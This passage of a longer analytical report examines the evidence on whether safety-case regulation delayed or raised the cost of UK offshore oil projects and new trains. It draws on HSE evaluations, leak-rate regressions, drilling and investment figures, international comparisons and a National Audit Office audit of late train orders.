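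The evaluation contains less about new projects. By March 1995 HSE had received thirteen design safety cases, which companies then had to submit for new installations. Some arrived too late for HSE's comments to have much effect. A company can describe a design in detail only once the design is well advanced, so a detailed case was almost bound to be late. HSE expected the problem to grow as companies began to build faster to cut costs. The regulator did little to delay the projects that submitted late, but their owners missed the chance to fix problems cheaply. HSE took no enforcement action over late submissions during the transition, so a stricter regulator might have caused more delay.

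HSE did not refuse any company's safety case, but at least one rig left the market. HSE objected that the owner of a semi-submersible drilling rig had not shown that the risks to its crew were tolerable and was not committed to upgrading it. The owner withdrew the safety case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain. HSE gives this only as an example of the changes that followed its assessments, so other rigs may have left too. Losing a rig this way reduces the supply of drilling, which is a cost, but it also removes a danger that the owner was unwilling to fix.

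For most companies, assessment consisted of correspondence. HSE raised its concerns in "issue notes", and by March 1995 it had sent 588 about concerns that would or might prevent it from accepting a safety case if the company did not resolve them. In a sample of issue notes that HSE examined, about 10 per cent had led to tangible safety improvements, 45 per cent to a clearer argument in the safety case and 45 per cent to extra information. The improvements, such as replacing six mooring lines on a floating platform, cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each.

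Nine-tenths of HSE's questions seem to have produced only text, but that share is a poor measure of the regime's effect, because companies knew that HSE would check their cases and made improvements before submitting them. The £780 million spent on plant includes these improvements, while the issue notes cover only what the companies had left out. Still, if only one question in ten led to a physical or management change, HSE could probably have asked fewer.

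### Small firms and drilling companies

Managers generally supported the safety case. Their main complaint was that the process was too bureaucratic and inflexible, especially for smaller companies. Drilling companies were the least convinced. They pointed out that Parliament had acted after an explosion on a production platform, and that many of the hazards of production did not exist on a drilling rig. One of the five drilling companies was negative about the whole regime.

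The researchers attributed only £56 to £134 million, or 2 to 5 per cent, of the industry's safety spending after Piper Alpha to drilling companies, although these companies needed about 85 safety cases. A production platform might need a new refuge costing millions, whereas a drilling rig often needed little new equipment but still needed a safety case. The safety case therefore looked much more like paperwork to a drilling company than to an oil company. The spending figures are rough because only three drilling companies supplied data.

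One manager objected to writing a separate safety case for each of several identical installations, work that type approval would mostly have avoided.

Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* reports that HSE's timetable was also a particular problem for operators with many installations, since they had to finish all their assessments by the end of 1993. A company that has to write every case at once gains less from economies of scale, because it cannot learn from the first before starting the second.

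### The simpler rules of 2005

HSE commissioned a further study, AUPEC's *Evaluation of the offshore safety legislative regime* (1999). In 2004 the Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, judged the requirements fundamentally sound. The revision that followed kept the safety case but reduced the number of documents.

HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) compares the 1992 and 2005 rules for a production platform with a 25-year life. The operator might have had to submit sixteen safety cases under the 1992 rules, but would submit six under the 2005 rules. Of the ten no longer required, six were three-yearly updates, three covered joint operations with another installation, and one was the design safety case. The comparison assumes four major modifications over the platform's life, so the numbers will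 vary.

The 2005 rules replaced the design safety case with the earlier notification described in the first section. This change made HSE more likely to accept the later safety case on first submission. HSE also moved staff from reading documents to inspecting platforms. Much of the paperwork required in 1992 was therefore probably unnecessary, or at least less valuable than the inspections that replaced it.

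### The 2019 review

In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers. The European Union responded with a directive modelled largely on the British rules, and Britain had to revise its own rules to match. The revised regulations of 2015 required safety cases to cover environmental damage and each company to have a written corporate policy on preventing major accidents. HSE's *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations* estimates what companies spent on these changes. Its baseline is the 2005 regime, so the estimate leaves out what companies were already spending on safety cases.

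The government had forecast a one-off cost of £66 million for 386 installations. HSE's best estimate afterwards was £43 million for 320 installations. This looks like a large error in estimating the cost of compliance, but much of the gap arose because there were fewer installations. The forecast included 34 production installations and 32 others that never made the transition. At the forecast costs of £180,000 and £160,000 each, they account for

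34 × £180,000 + 32 × £160,000 = £11.2 million,

or about half of the £23 million gap. At the revised costs of £140,000 and £120,000, they account for £8.6 million, which is closer to two-fifths. The cost per installation was therefore only 22 to 25 per cent below the forecast, much the same margin as in 1995.

Even that difference is uncertain. HSE told companies the government's forecast and asked whether it was "about right", which tends to pull answers towards the forecast. Between five and fifteen respondents answered each cost question. HSE's revised range runs from £17 million to £68 million, which includes the original forecast. The regulator's own charges for assessing the changes were easier to measure, and came to about £8,100 per installation.

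Companies with more installations seem to have paid less per installation. Some large companies said that once they had described their safety and environmental management system for a few installations, they could copy the description for the others. Smaller companies found the description long and complex, and it took them time and staff to produce. One respondent put its cost at £1,500 per installation, while three others put it between £20,000 and £30,000. Not every large company agreed, and HSE did not have enough data to calculate costs by company size. The evidence supports the prediction about fixed costs, but these sums are much too small to drive a company out of the North Sea.

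Each company needed only one new corporate policy, however many installations it had. HSE estimated the cost at about £49,000 per company.

Companies spent the £43 million on writing, checking and explaining documents, and none of it on changes to plant, whereas in 1995 four-fifths of the money went on equipment. They also saw less benefit this time. Burger (2019), who wrote the review's companion report on the evidence, found that eight of 21 duty holders disagreed that the new rules had further improved safety and environmental protection, while six agreed. Yet 20 of the 21 thought a safety case was the most effective way to control major hazards. They seem to have valued the regime but seen little need for this addition. They were also established operators, who had already paid to learn the system.

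Companies complained that safety cases keep getting longer. Some now exceed 1,000 pages, and participants in HSE's workshops said the length discourages workers from reading them. One duty holder thought most of the safety case was "superfluous detail" demanded by the regulator. The 2005 revision reduced the number of submissions but did not stop each document from growing.

The 2015 change also shows how uncertainty burdens the first companies to comply the most. Owners of drilling rigs and other non-production installations had only about a year to submit their revised cases, and early on they had little guidance. One company had to submit before the new rules took effect. Inspectors disagreed about how much detail they wanted, and the corporate policies ranged from four pages to well over twenty. The regulator's assessments became quicker as both sides learned what was required, and some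 companies expected later installations to cost less for the same reason.

The survey contains only hints about innovation. One duty holder said a disadvantage of the new rules was that having to give three months' notice of a material change prevented quick decisions and changes. Another said the transition had interfered with concurrent applications to modify installations. In 1995, managers had worried most that new supporting regulations on fire and explosion would bring back prescriptive rules, which would have reduced their freedom to choose new methods. All these comments came from companies that were still operating, and nobody asked them which designs they had postponed or abandoned.

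## What statistics and comparisons between countries show about offshore oil

The official surveys depended on what companies remembered and were willing to report. Leak records, drilling counts and figures from other countries depend less on companies' opinions of the rules. They suggest that offshore safety improved under the safety-case regime and that the North Sea stayed busy, but it is much harder to show that the regime caused either.

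### Leaks of oil and gas

Disasters like Piper Alpha are too rare for statistical analysis, so researchers count hydrocarbon releases, which are unintended escapes of oil or gas that can cause a fire or explosion if they ignite. The UK continental shelf had 4,294 releases between 1992 and 2012, of which 192 were major, 2,003 significant and 2,099 minor.

These figures come from Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, who tested whether the rate of releases fell between 1995 and 2011. They grouped installations by type, region, water depth and age, and fitted this equation to the number of releases in each group in each year:

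ln(expected releases) = a + b × year + (effects of type, region, depth and age) + ln(number of installations)

The last term turns the count into a rate per installation, so that closing a platform does not look like an improvement in safety. The terms in brackets allow for changes in the mix of installations, which matter because installations in more than 100 metres of water had 70 per cent more releases than those in shallower water, and installations in the southern North Sea had about 76 per cent fewer than those in the north. The coefficient b measures how the rate changed from year to year for otherwise similar installations.

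The estimated rate fell by 3.2 per cent a year, a statistically significant decline. Over the sixteen years from 1995 to 2011, this compounds to 0.968^16 = 0.59, a fall of about 41 per cent. The paper also reports a fall of 21 per cent for the whole period, but this seems to be a misreading of another result, an average of 0.21 fewer releases per group each year.

The trend stops being significant once the model includes the oil price, which could affect both how hard companies run their platforms and how much they spend on maintenance. The table shows the estimated yearly change under two statistical models:

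| Model | Trend without oil price | With oil price | With oil price and production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | −3.2% (significant) | −0.8% | +2.1% |
| Negative binomial | −3.6% (significant) | −5.1% | −2.9% |

The negative binomial model fits these data much better than the Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. The actual variance was nearly four times as large as that assumption allows. In the Poisson model, the oil price seems to explain most of the fall. In the negative binomial model, adding the oil price makes the estimated fall larger but much less certain, with a margin of error from a fall of about 11 per cent a year to a rise of about 1 per cent. The price rose over the same years, so the model can't easily separate its effect from that of time. Accounting for the oil price therefore doesn't disprove the improvement, but it leaves only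 weak evidence of a steady trend.

The timing is a more serious problem for the safety-case explanation. Acheampong and colleagues also estimated the rate for each year. Until 2004 it stayed within about 8 per cent of its 1995 level. It then dropped to 10 per cent below that level in 2005, 30 per cent below in 2007 and about 40 per cent below from 2008 to 2010. The estimate for 2011 is almost five times the 1995 level, but this is probably a data error, because the raw counts show no such surge.

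Operators had obtained acceptance for their existing platforms by November 1995, so it is hard to credit that requirement with a fall that began ten years later. Closer inspection may be a better explanation. Between 2000 and 2004, HSE carried out inspections aimed at reducing releases. According to Paterson, these left HSE worried about the condition of the platforms, and it started a further programme to inspect the maintenance of safety-critical equipment on about 100 installations. The 2005 rules also let HSE move staff from reading documents to visiting platforms. Safety cases may still have helped, because they identified the equipment that inspectors needed to check.

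Even a steady fall would not have shown that the safety case regime reduced releases. The regression's data begin after the regime did, so it cannot compare releases before and after the change. It also has no comparison group, such as similar platforms under prescriptive rules, and no data on maintenance spending or inspections. Anything else that improved gradually after 1995 would look the same as an effect of the safety case. Kemp and Acheampong (2020), in *Economic and Policy Perspectives in Health, Safety and Environment*, themselves associate the industry's better record with newer technology as well as a better understanding of risk.

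The improvement itself was probably real. Major releases fell from an average of 19 in 1997/98 to 3.6 in 2011/12, while minor ones went up and down. If companies had only become less willing to report leaks, the minor ones would probably have disappeared from the records first, because they are easier to hide.

### Drilling, investment and output

Offshore activity did not collapse when the safety-case rules arrived. The table gives the available counts of offshore wells. Exploration wells look for oil and gas, appraisal wells measure what a company has found, and development wells produce it.

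| Year | Exploration and appraisal wells | Development wells |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 113 | 85 |
| 1987 | 132 | 126 |
| 1990 | 224 | |
| 1998 | | 289 |
| 2013 | 44 | 120 |
| 2025 | 3 | 38 |

The counts for the 1980s are from Hansard (1988), those for 1990 to 2013 from Oilfield Technology's *A boost for UK offshore drilling?*, and those for 2025 from the North Sea Transition Authority (NSTA). The total number of wells peaked at 396 in 1996, three years after the rules came into force.

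Exploration peaked earlier. Companies drilled 157 exploration wells in 1990 but only 15 in 2013. Spending on exploration and appraisal peaked at £1,955 million in 1991, according to CEIC's *United Kingdom Energy Overview*. The peak came before the regulations, but it is still plausible that safety cases reduced exploration, because companies had known since November 1990 that a requirement was likely. Mobile rigs also drill most exploration wells, and their owners found safety cases less worthwhile than other companies did.

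However, a tax reform in 1993 gave companies another reason to explore less. Until then, they could deduct exploration costs directly from petroleum revenue tax, so a dry well cost them little. The reform ended this relief in the same year the safety-case rules took effect, so national drilling totals cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Tax had a large influence on the industry throughout. Government revenue from oil and gas fell from £12.2 billion in 1984/85 to £1.3 billion in 1992/93, as prices fell and new reliefs took effect, according to NSTA's *Tax table November 2020* (2020).

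Investment grew in the years before the rules, from £2.1 billion in 1988 (Hansard 1990) to an estimated £3.5 billion in 1990 (Hansard 1991). In a 1992 government survey, when companies knew roughly what the safety case would require, they reported plans to invest about £4.7 billion in each of the next three years (Hansard 1993). Actual spending may have differed, and some of the money may have been for the safety improvements themselves. By 2000, after the oil price had crashed and begun to recover, investment was close to £3 billion (Hansard, *Energy sector*).

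Oil & Gas Journal's *Studies project development off UK* reports a forecast from the early 1990s, based on the plans of more than 55 companies, that oil production would peak in 1995 at 30 to 45 per cent above its 1991 level. Output peaked four years later, in 1999, at about 4.5 million barrels of oil equivalent a day. This suggests that the safety case did not hurt output much more than companies had feared. But their forecast already allowed for the rules, so it does not show what output would have been without them.

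Output also responds slowly to new rules. UK output peaked in 1999, but companies made only six new discoveries on the UK continental shelf that year (World Oil, 2000). Much of that year's oil came from fields found and planned long before, some of them under the old rules.

Activity might have risen faster without the rules, so its rise does not show that they were harmless. The national totals could also have risen even if the rules kept some small fields from being developed. In 1993 British waters had 230 undeveloped fields, averaging less than 50 million barrels each. The fixed cost of a safety case matters more for a field of that size than for a large one. To find the effect, researchers would need to know which of these fields companies rejected and why.

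### New technology

Companies adopted several new technologies under the safety-case rules. Woolfson, Foster and Beck report that by January 1996 operators had made considerable progress in connecting outlying wells to existing pipelines through unstaffed equipment on the seabed. The extra production contributed to record output in 1995. Subsea wells also put fewer people at risk. A company that connects a well to an existing platform presumably has to revise that platform's safety case rather than write a new one, so the rules may have made subsea wells more attractive.

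Operators also used floating production vessels, especially in deeper water, and developed high-pressure, high-temperature fields, where the reservoir is above 690 times atmospheric pressure and 150°C. Although such equipment had little operating history, the safety-case regime did not exclude it. The regime may have delayed some projects.

The evidence on the safety of floating equipment is mixed. Acheampong and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the release rates of mobile and fixed installations. In water deeper than 100 metres, their estimates imply about a quarter fewer releases on mobile installations, but the mobile category includes drilling rigs and accommodation units as well as production vessels.

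It is unclear whether goal-setting rules made companies adopt these technologies earlier, because companies had a strong financial reason to adopt them under any rules. Platforms were too expensive for many of the remaining fields. A better test would compare when British, Norwegian and American operators first used each technology in similar water depths and reservoirs, but no such comparison seems to exist.

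### CRINE

The industry attributed much of the change in the 1990s to CRINE, the Cost Reduction Initiative for the New Era. According to *Power, Ideology and the Regulation of Safety* (Whyte, 1999), CRINE began as a group of project managers who met in a London pub in the summer of 1992. The UK Offshore Operators Association, which represented the oil companies, then adopted it, and the government later helped pay for it.

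The aim was to make new developments 30 per cent cheaper and finish them four to six months sooner. *Operators Target U.K. Cost Cuts* (Knott, 1993) reports the working group's view that developing a North Sea field could cost four to six times as much as in places such as the Gulf of Mexico. The group blamed complicated specifications, non-standard materials, adversarial contracts and the uncontrolled cost of documents and certification. One project manager said operators had tended to do everything differently on each platform.

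In the group's account, safety paperwork was one of several causes, and the safety case could have been only a small part of it. The group reported in the same year that the regulations came into force, so most of the cost gap must have built up under the earlier prescriptive rules. Freedom to design every platform differently had also been expensive. CRINE encouraged companies to use standard equipment, which would make it easier to reuse parts of a safety case.

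Estimates of how much CRINE saved vary. Woolfson, Foster and Beck report that within three years capital costs had fallen by at least a third in most areas. Oil & Gas Journal's *Production at what cost?* (2000) cites a Centre for Global Energy Studies finding that the average cost of a North Sea barrel fell from $14.70 in 1991 to $12.20 in 1998, a drop of only 17 per cent. Both figures could be right, because the average includes old fields, where companies had already paid for the platforms at the old prices.

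Neither figure measures what the safety case cost. Companies spent heavily on safety in the same years that they simplified designs and cut staff, so a fall in total cost shows only that the savings were larger than any added cost.

CRINE may also have made delay more likely, because faster construction leaves less time for the safety-case review to overlap with it. But Knott does not list approval among the reasons that projects took so long, and none of these studies measured how long finished projects waited for acceptance.

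### Did cost-cutting weaken the regime?

Critics of the regime thought it gave companies too much freedom, which the companies used to save money at workers' expense. When Whyte interviewed offshore workers, managers and inspectors in the 1990s, almost all the workers rejected the claim that CRINE was compatible with better safety. The offshore workforce fell from about 35,000 in 1991 to 27,000 in 1995, and a new operator on one platform cut the workforce there by a third in four months.

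Workers described backlogs and shortages of maintenance staff. One had found a valve lying on the deck beside its pipe, although the paperwork listed it as installed. On another platform, workers did maintenance without a permit because they feared losing future contracts if they objected. If these accounts are accurate, a platform could have an accepted safety case while its crew ignored the permit system, whose failure had led to the Piper Alpha disaster.

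Woolfson made a similar argument about the government. He and his colleagues obtained confidential correspondence showing that the operators' association had worked with officials on a list of regulations to remove. He also pointed to an inspection that had found serious maintenance failings on Piper Bravo, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha. According to some of his sources, eleven important safety valves had not worked properly during a shutdown.

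Woolfson saw no significant improvement in the rate of deaths and serious injuries since Piper Alpha, and accused the industry of manipulating its injury figures. Whyte explains that companies might do this because operators used the rate of injuries causing more than three days off work to choose contractors. A contractor could therefore win work by preventing injuries or by discouraging workers from reporting them.

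Whyte's interviews are not a representative sample. He wrote from the workers' standpoint and had help from an offshore union, so the workers he interviewed may have been more dissatisfied than average. However, he notes that HSE's 1995 evaluation also found concern about the effect of staff cuts and heavier workloads on safety.

HSE's later inspections gave the critics stronger support. In 2007 HSE reported that maintenance management varied considerably in quality, even between platforms of the same company. Structures and the main equipment containing oil and gas were in reasonable condition, but other pipes and valves were deteriorating. HSE also found that engineers had lost influence within companies, and Paterson infers that financial departments had gained it. Operators were meant to update their safety cases as conditions changed, and these findings suggest that some had not.

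The industry replied that CRINE supported safety. One president of the operators' association called it "the industry's contribution to safety", and HSE agreed that it was no threat to safety. The argument has some merit, because a simpler platform with a smaller crew exposes fewer people to danger. But a smaller crew on an old platform may be unable to maintain it, and most of Whyte's examples were of this kind.

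Paterson offers a better defence of the regime. He accepts that the maintenance findings were troubling but asks what should replace the safety case. Under prescriptive rules, officials would have to write detailed requirements for an industry that had become much more complicated since 1990. He thinks it is easier for a regulator to look for the risks that a company is missing. HSE did find these problems before they caused a disaster, but about a decade after workers had described similar ones to Whyte.

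The record of leaks does not clearly support either side. Releases per installation stayed roughly level in the late 1990s. We would expect a rise if cost-cutting had made platforms generally more dangerous, and a fall if the regime had kept reducing risk as intended. Acheampong and colleagues recommend special attention to installations aged 10 to 20 years, which they associate with CRINE. But installations of that age in 1995 dated from 1975 to 1985, before CRINE existed, so their results on age cannot show whether CRINE's cheaper designs leaked more.

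Most plausibly, a safety case can identify the equipment that keeps a platform safe but cannot ensure that a company under financial pressure maintains it. Ensuring maintenance depends on later inspections, which cost the regulator money but do not delay new projects.

### Norway, the United States and Australia

Norway also moved to goal-setting rules offshore. Hopkins (2013), in *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation*, treats its system as essentially a safety-case regime and compares it with the prescriptive American system, using figures that offshore regulators collected for 2007 to 2009. Fires, collisions and losses of well control were less likely in Norwegian waters, and the death rate was lower, but reported injuries were about twice as common.

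Hopkins argues that injury figures depend heavily on how willing people are to report injuries, while deaths are harder to leave unreported. He concludes that Norway controlled the risk of major accidents better. That seems likely, but three years of data from two countries cannot show that the form of regulation was the reason. The countries also differed in their oilfields, their companies and the relations between workers and managers.

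Cost comparisons have the same problem. In the study by the Centre for Global Energy Studies, a barrel cost $11.50 to produce in Britain and $8.10 in Norway. Both had goal-setting rules, so something else, such as the size of the fields, must explain much of the gap. Taxes differed even more. A comparison that Whyte cites put the government's share at 81.7 per cent in Norway, 53.5 per cent in the United States and 31.1 per cent in Britain. Taxes and geology would probably have mattered far more than the safety case to an investor choosing between these countries.

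Before the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, one American agency promoted offshore development, regulated its safety and collected the revenue. The government then divided these tasks among three bodies, much as Britain had separated safety from licensing after Piper Alpha. It also required each operator to have a safety and environmental management system based on a hazard analysis.

*Explaining "Safety Case"* (Hopkins, 2012) points out that American operators still did not have to get that analysis accepted before starting work. The head of the new regulator said it would do very few audits itself, so that companies would take responsibility for their own safety. The system therefore resembled the British onshore rules of 1984 more than the offshore rules of 1992.

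This difference could help isolate the cost of acceptance. In his 2013 paper, Hopkins argues that the extra burden of a safety case would be negligible for an American company that already analysed its hazards properly. Companies that did the work badly would have to spend more, which he thinks is right, and all operators would probably have to pay for a larger regulator. His argument is persuasive about the cost of analysis and equipment, but it leaves out the cost of waiting, which even a careful company might bear.

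Prescriptive rules can also cause uncertainty. In 2009 the American workplace safety regulator proposed fining BP $87 million for failing to reduce risks at its Texas City refinery, where an earlier explosion had killed workers. BP disputed whether existing relief valves had to meet an industry standard, arguing that the standard was only a recommended practice and that most refineries did not meet it. Hopkins writes that under an ALARP duty like Britain's, the question would have been whether better valves were a reasonable precaution. BP would then have found it harder to rely on a gap in the rules, but it would not have had a precise requirement to plan for.

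Australia also uses safety cases for offshore petroleum. Hopkins, drawing on the Australian and British regimes, stresses that safety cases work well only under a competent and independent regulator, and warns that many governments have passed the legislation without funding one. A comparison of countries with and without safety cases may therefore partly reflect the quality of their regulators. Hopkins gives no figures for accidents, costs or approval times in Australia, so its experience adds little to the evidence on innovation.

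### How few disasters the evidence contains

Hopkins wrote his 2013 paper for the US Chemical Safety Board because American agencies usually have to show that the benefits of a new rule justify its costs. He concludes that nobody can reliably quantify the benefits of a safety-case regime, mainly because major disasters are so rare. The North Sea had two in the 1980s: Piper Alpha and the capsizing of the Alexander Kielland rig in Norwegian waters, which killed 123 people. It had none with a comparable loss of life in the following 25 years.

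A safety expert whom Hopkins quotes extended the earlier rate and found that one might have expected six more disasters. But this exaggerates the earlier danger because it starts the count in the decade when both disasters happened. Starting in 1965, when the North Sea industry was new, and dividing the years to 2013 into two equal halves puts both disasters in the first half. If each disaster was equally likely to happen in either half, this would occur by chance one time in four. For Britain alone, which had one disaster, it would occur one time in two. The evidence is a little stronger than this because there were few platforms in the 1960s, but it is still weak.

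The European Commission tried to avoid the problem when it argued for the directive that followed Deepwater Horizon. It assumed that safety cases would halve the losses from major accidents because British injury and death rates had halved. Hopkins rejects this reasoning because companies can prevent falls and crushed fingers while neglecting the equipment that prevents explosions, and several had low injury rates just before a disaster. He thinks the fall of at least 50 per cent in major and significant hydrocarbon releases is better evidence that the risk of a major accident fell, though not that it halved.

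Even if one knew how many disasters a regime prevents, the result would depend on how one values the lives saved. At $2.4 million per life, the British figure that the Commission used, the 167 deaths on Piper Alpha represent a loss of about $400 million. Hopkins also mentions a rule of thumb that counts a disaster as the square of the number of deaths, because large disasters do wider harm to society. With his example of $10 million for a single death, the loss becomes

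167² × $10 million = $279 billion,

or about 700 times as much. He does not recommend using this rule, but it shows how easily a choice of values could decide whether a safety-case regime passes a cost-benefit test. He prefers to defend safety cases on grounds of fairness and justice. For example, he argues that companies should pay to prevent pollution whose full cost nobody could calculate afterwards. These arguments may justify the regime, but they do not show what it costs in lost innovation.

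Disasters can also cause delay. After Deepwater Horizon, the American government suspended drilling, with estimated losses of billions of dollars and tens of thousands of jobs. A moratorium stops careful companies too, whereas a slow safety-case review usually delays only one project. If a safety-case regime prevents even one such shutdown, it could save the industry more time than its reviews take. The likelihood of this depends on how many disasters the regime prevents, and the offshore record is too short to show that.

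## Audits and inquiries into delayed trains and military aircraft

Unlike national statistics, audits and public inquiries can often show why a particular project was late, because investigators read the contracts and question the people involved. But they mostly cover projects that went wrong, and they don't cover accidents that safety cases prevented, so they cannot show how often safety cases cause delay or save lives. They are more useful for finding out how a delay came about and how much of it had nothing to do with safety.

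### How a new train won approval

When the government broke up British Rail, a company called Railtrack took over the track and signals. Private train companies ran the services using leased trains. Network Rail replaced Railtrack in 2002 and took over its role in approving trains.

In *Improving passenger rail services through new trains* (2004), the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, describes how new trains were approved. An accredited engineering body first certified that the train met the industry's standards. The companies introducing the train also wrote a safety case for it, arguing for instance that it would fit the tunnels and platforms and that its electrical equipment would not disturb the signals. A Railtrack panel then judged whether the risk was as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The companies needed the panel's approval before testing the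 train on the network and again, based on an updated safety case, before it could carry passengers. The Railway Inspectorate, which was part of HSE, also had to approve the train, and it took the panel's view as evidence.

The law separately required every train company to have a safety case for its whole operation. A company had to revise it when introducing a new train, and by 2004 HSE had to accept the revision. The auditors counted this as one of at least 60 stages and did not list it among the main causes of delay. The evidence about late trains therefore mostly concerns the vehicle safety case that Railtrack judged, and shows little about the operators' statutory safety cases, which Britain abolished in 2006.

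### Safety cases written after the train

Complaints about the process began as early as 1996, when Lord Berkeley asked the government whether £400 million of new trains were waiting for Railtrack's approval, and whether approval could take two years. Hansard records that the minister, Viscount Goschen, did not have the figure but passed on Railtrack's account. Railtrack said it could accept a well-reasoned safety case within weeks, and that acceptance had been fairly simple when the manufacturer developed the case alongside the design. It said companies that wrote the case afterwards were taking a long time to produce it.

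Goschen added that safety assessment was "not delaying the introduction of these trains at present". He said this was because some of the waiting trains had other engineering problems, which does not explain what was delaying the rest.

Railtrack had an interest in blaming the manufacturers, but its explanation is plausible. Before a train is built, an engineer can fix a gap in the safety argument by changing the design, whereas afterwards the manufacturer may have to repeat tests or rebuild parts of the train. The National Audit Office found that new trains took an average of 32 months from order to service, so a review lasting a few weeks, or even six months, could have overlapped with construction. However, manufacturers that wrote their safety cases early may have been better organised, and might have delivered on time under any rules.

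Both the safety case requirement and the company's late start contribute to this kind of delay. A company that started earlier could have met the same requirement with much less delay. In the North Sea, HSE did little to delay projects whose design safety cases arrived late, but on the railway the finished trains had to wait.

By January 2001, 750 new vehicles, or about 200 trains, were late. The government told the Commons that the "rigorous safety approvals process" was partly responsible (Hansard, 2001). It also blamed technical faults that were found only when the trains were running. Quicker approval would not have prevented these faults, though it might have revealed them sooner.

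### How late the trains were

The 2004 audit covers all 47 orders for new trains since privatisation, a total of 4,542 vehicles worth £4.2 billion. It therefore avoids the problem of looking only at failures. By November 2003 most of the orders were late:

| Stage of the order | Orders | Late, or expected to be late |
|---|---|---|
| Fully delivered | 30 | 23 |
| Partly delivered | 8 | 6 |
| Not yet in service | 9 | 4 |
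| Total | 47 | 33 |

Delays on the completed orders ranged from a month to more than two and a half years and averaged more than seven months. The auditors measured the delay to the first vehicle in each order, so the figures are only a rough guide to when the rest of the fleet arrived.

Seven of the completed orders were on time or early, which shows that a company could get through the approval process without delay. Theory predicts that repeat orders of designs Railtrack had already approved should be quickest, but the audit does not show whether most of these seven were repeat orders.

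South West Trains ordered a fleet in May 1997 that was still not fully in service more than six years later. Virgin CrossCountry missed a January 2001 deadline. c2c, which runs trains between London and Essex, missed a November 1999 deadline, and the authorities revised its franchise terms six times.

The c2c trains had problems that faster safety approval would not have solved. The company hesitated to use them because they were unreliable and it feared breaching its franchise agreement. Three months after entering service, they ran only 1,000 miles between technical faults, against a contract target of 62,500. They later reached 50,000 miles, so the early trains needed a period of repair regardless of the safety rules.

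The authorities also estimated what some of the delays cost passengers, valuing the lost benefits at £46 million for Virgin CrossCountry and less than £1 million for c2c. The difference reflects the length of the delay, the number of trains and the disruption to passengers. Of the £46 million, £33 million was for faster journeys that did not happen, partly because of problems with Railtrack's infrastructure. Only part of these costs came from safety approval, and the size of that part is unknown.

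### The six causes of delay

The National Audit Office identified six main causes of late and unreliable trains. It also surveyed the 15 train companies that had introduced new trains and reported how many blamed certain problems for delays. The table lists these numbers next to the closest matching cause. The last column is a judgement about whether the problem would have existed without a safety case.

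| Cause | Companies reporting a related problem | Without a safety case? |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven orders, leading to a shortage of skilled engineers and managers | 12 for manufacturing, 7 for management | Would remain |
| Too many organisations with different interests | No figure | Would mostly remain |
| Non-standard track and trains | 9 for inadequate or multiple standards | Would mostly remain |
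| Poor information about the network | 11 for infrastructure problems | Would mostly remain |
| No clear pass or fail criteria for safety | No figure | Would mostly disappear |
| Too few places to test trains | No figure | Would partly remain |

The most common complaint was about manufacturing. Train companies ordered no new vehicles in 1994 or 1995 and only 12 in 1996, and many experienced engineers left the industry as a result. Orders then rose to 937 vehicles in 1998. According to the Strategic Rail Authority, which oversaw the train companies, some manufacturers tried to win work by promising delivery dates they could not meet.

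The train companies had a reason to blame manufacturers and Railtrack rather than themselves, and the survey did not measure how many months each problem added. But there is other evidence that the infrastructure was not ready. In southern England, the new trains needed more electricity than the old ones because they were heavier, accelerated faster and had air conditioning. The Strategic Rail Authority expected a backlog of about 300 finished vehicles in early 2004, mainly because engineers had not yet upgraded the power supply and other infrastructure, a problem that even a perfect safety case would not have solved.

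Other infrastructure problems did affect the safety case. A manufacturer had to prove to Railtrack that its train was compatible with the network, but Railtrack did not always supply the necessary data it held. Railtrack's records of its own network were also incomplete, so a manufacturer could not be sure that its train would fit every bridge or work with every signal. The manufacturers Bombardier and Alstom made a formal complaint in October 1999. In December 2001, the Rail Regulator concluded that some industry standards were unfit for purpose because they did not require Railtrack to provide the information that manufacturers needed.

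Railtrack also gained little when a new train entered service on time, because it was not a party to the contracts for new trains. It mainly wanted to avoid adding risk to the network, and a fatal derailment at Hatfield in October 2000 made it more cautious. The parties also had no agreed timetable for introducing a train. Offshore, HSE had no financial stake in a project either, but it worked to a published timetable.

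Virgin Trains tried to solve this problem in 1998 with a contract that required Railtrack to provide information and access for testing. The regulator encouraged other companies to do the same, but none did. Virgin's CrossCountry trains were late anyway, so the contract was at best a partial solution.

### Unclear standards for passing

Of the six causes, the lack of clear pass or fail criteria is most directly related to the safety case. Railtrack's panels had to decide whether a train's risk was ALARP, but they did not routinely apply clear thresholds and did not refer to similar cases. Companies cannot learn much from earlier decisions if assessors do not treat them as precedents, which helps explain why uncertainty might persist even after a regulator has made many decisions.

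The timing of the ALARP test made matters worse. HSE advised companies to apply it at the design stage, but they sometimes applied it only once the train was complete. Because ALARP becomes stricter as better safety measures become available, a design that would have passed when engineers drew it could fail by the time the train was built.

The auditors concluded that the process had the perverse effect of delaying safer new trains and keeping older, less safe ones running. Many of the old trains had slam doors, which passengers could open while the train was moving, and weak bodies that could ride over one another in a collision. Their conclusion supports the earlier prediction that strict rules for new designs keep old equipment in use longer.

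It is hard to say how much of this effect came from safety approval. The law required train companies to withdraw the oldest slam-door trains by the end of 2004, but the Strategic Rail Authority expected that up to 300 vehicles might have to run for six months longer. The main reasons for this delay were late orders and the unfinished power supply. The companies did not place four of the orders for replacement trains until 2002 or 2003.

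Some of the experts who advised the auditors thought the safety legislation was "a primary source of much of the uncertainty and delay", while others blamed how people interpreted it. Disagreement was to be expected, because the panel included manufacturers and train companies, who had to obtain the approvals, as well as HSE and Network Rail, who gave them. No one counted how many trains were late because of unclear criteria. Most train companies reported manufacturing and infrastructure problems, so those probably caused more of the delay, but the criteria may still have been decisive for some fleets.

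In some other European countries, a new train only had to be as safe as the existing ones. That standard is clearer but creates less pressure to improve safety. The audit did not compare approval times in those countries with Britain's, which would have helped to show how much delay the ALARP test caused.

### New designs and the cost of proving them

Companies ordered 13 new train designs between privatisation and 2003, with more advanced electronics than the trains they replaced. But the Strategic Rail Authority said that almost every order differed from earlier ones, even for the same class of train. Each variation required more testing and approval, so companies lost much of the saving they could have made by reusing an earlier safety case.

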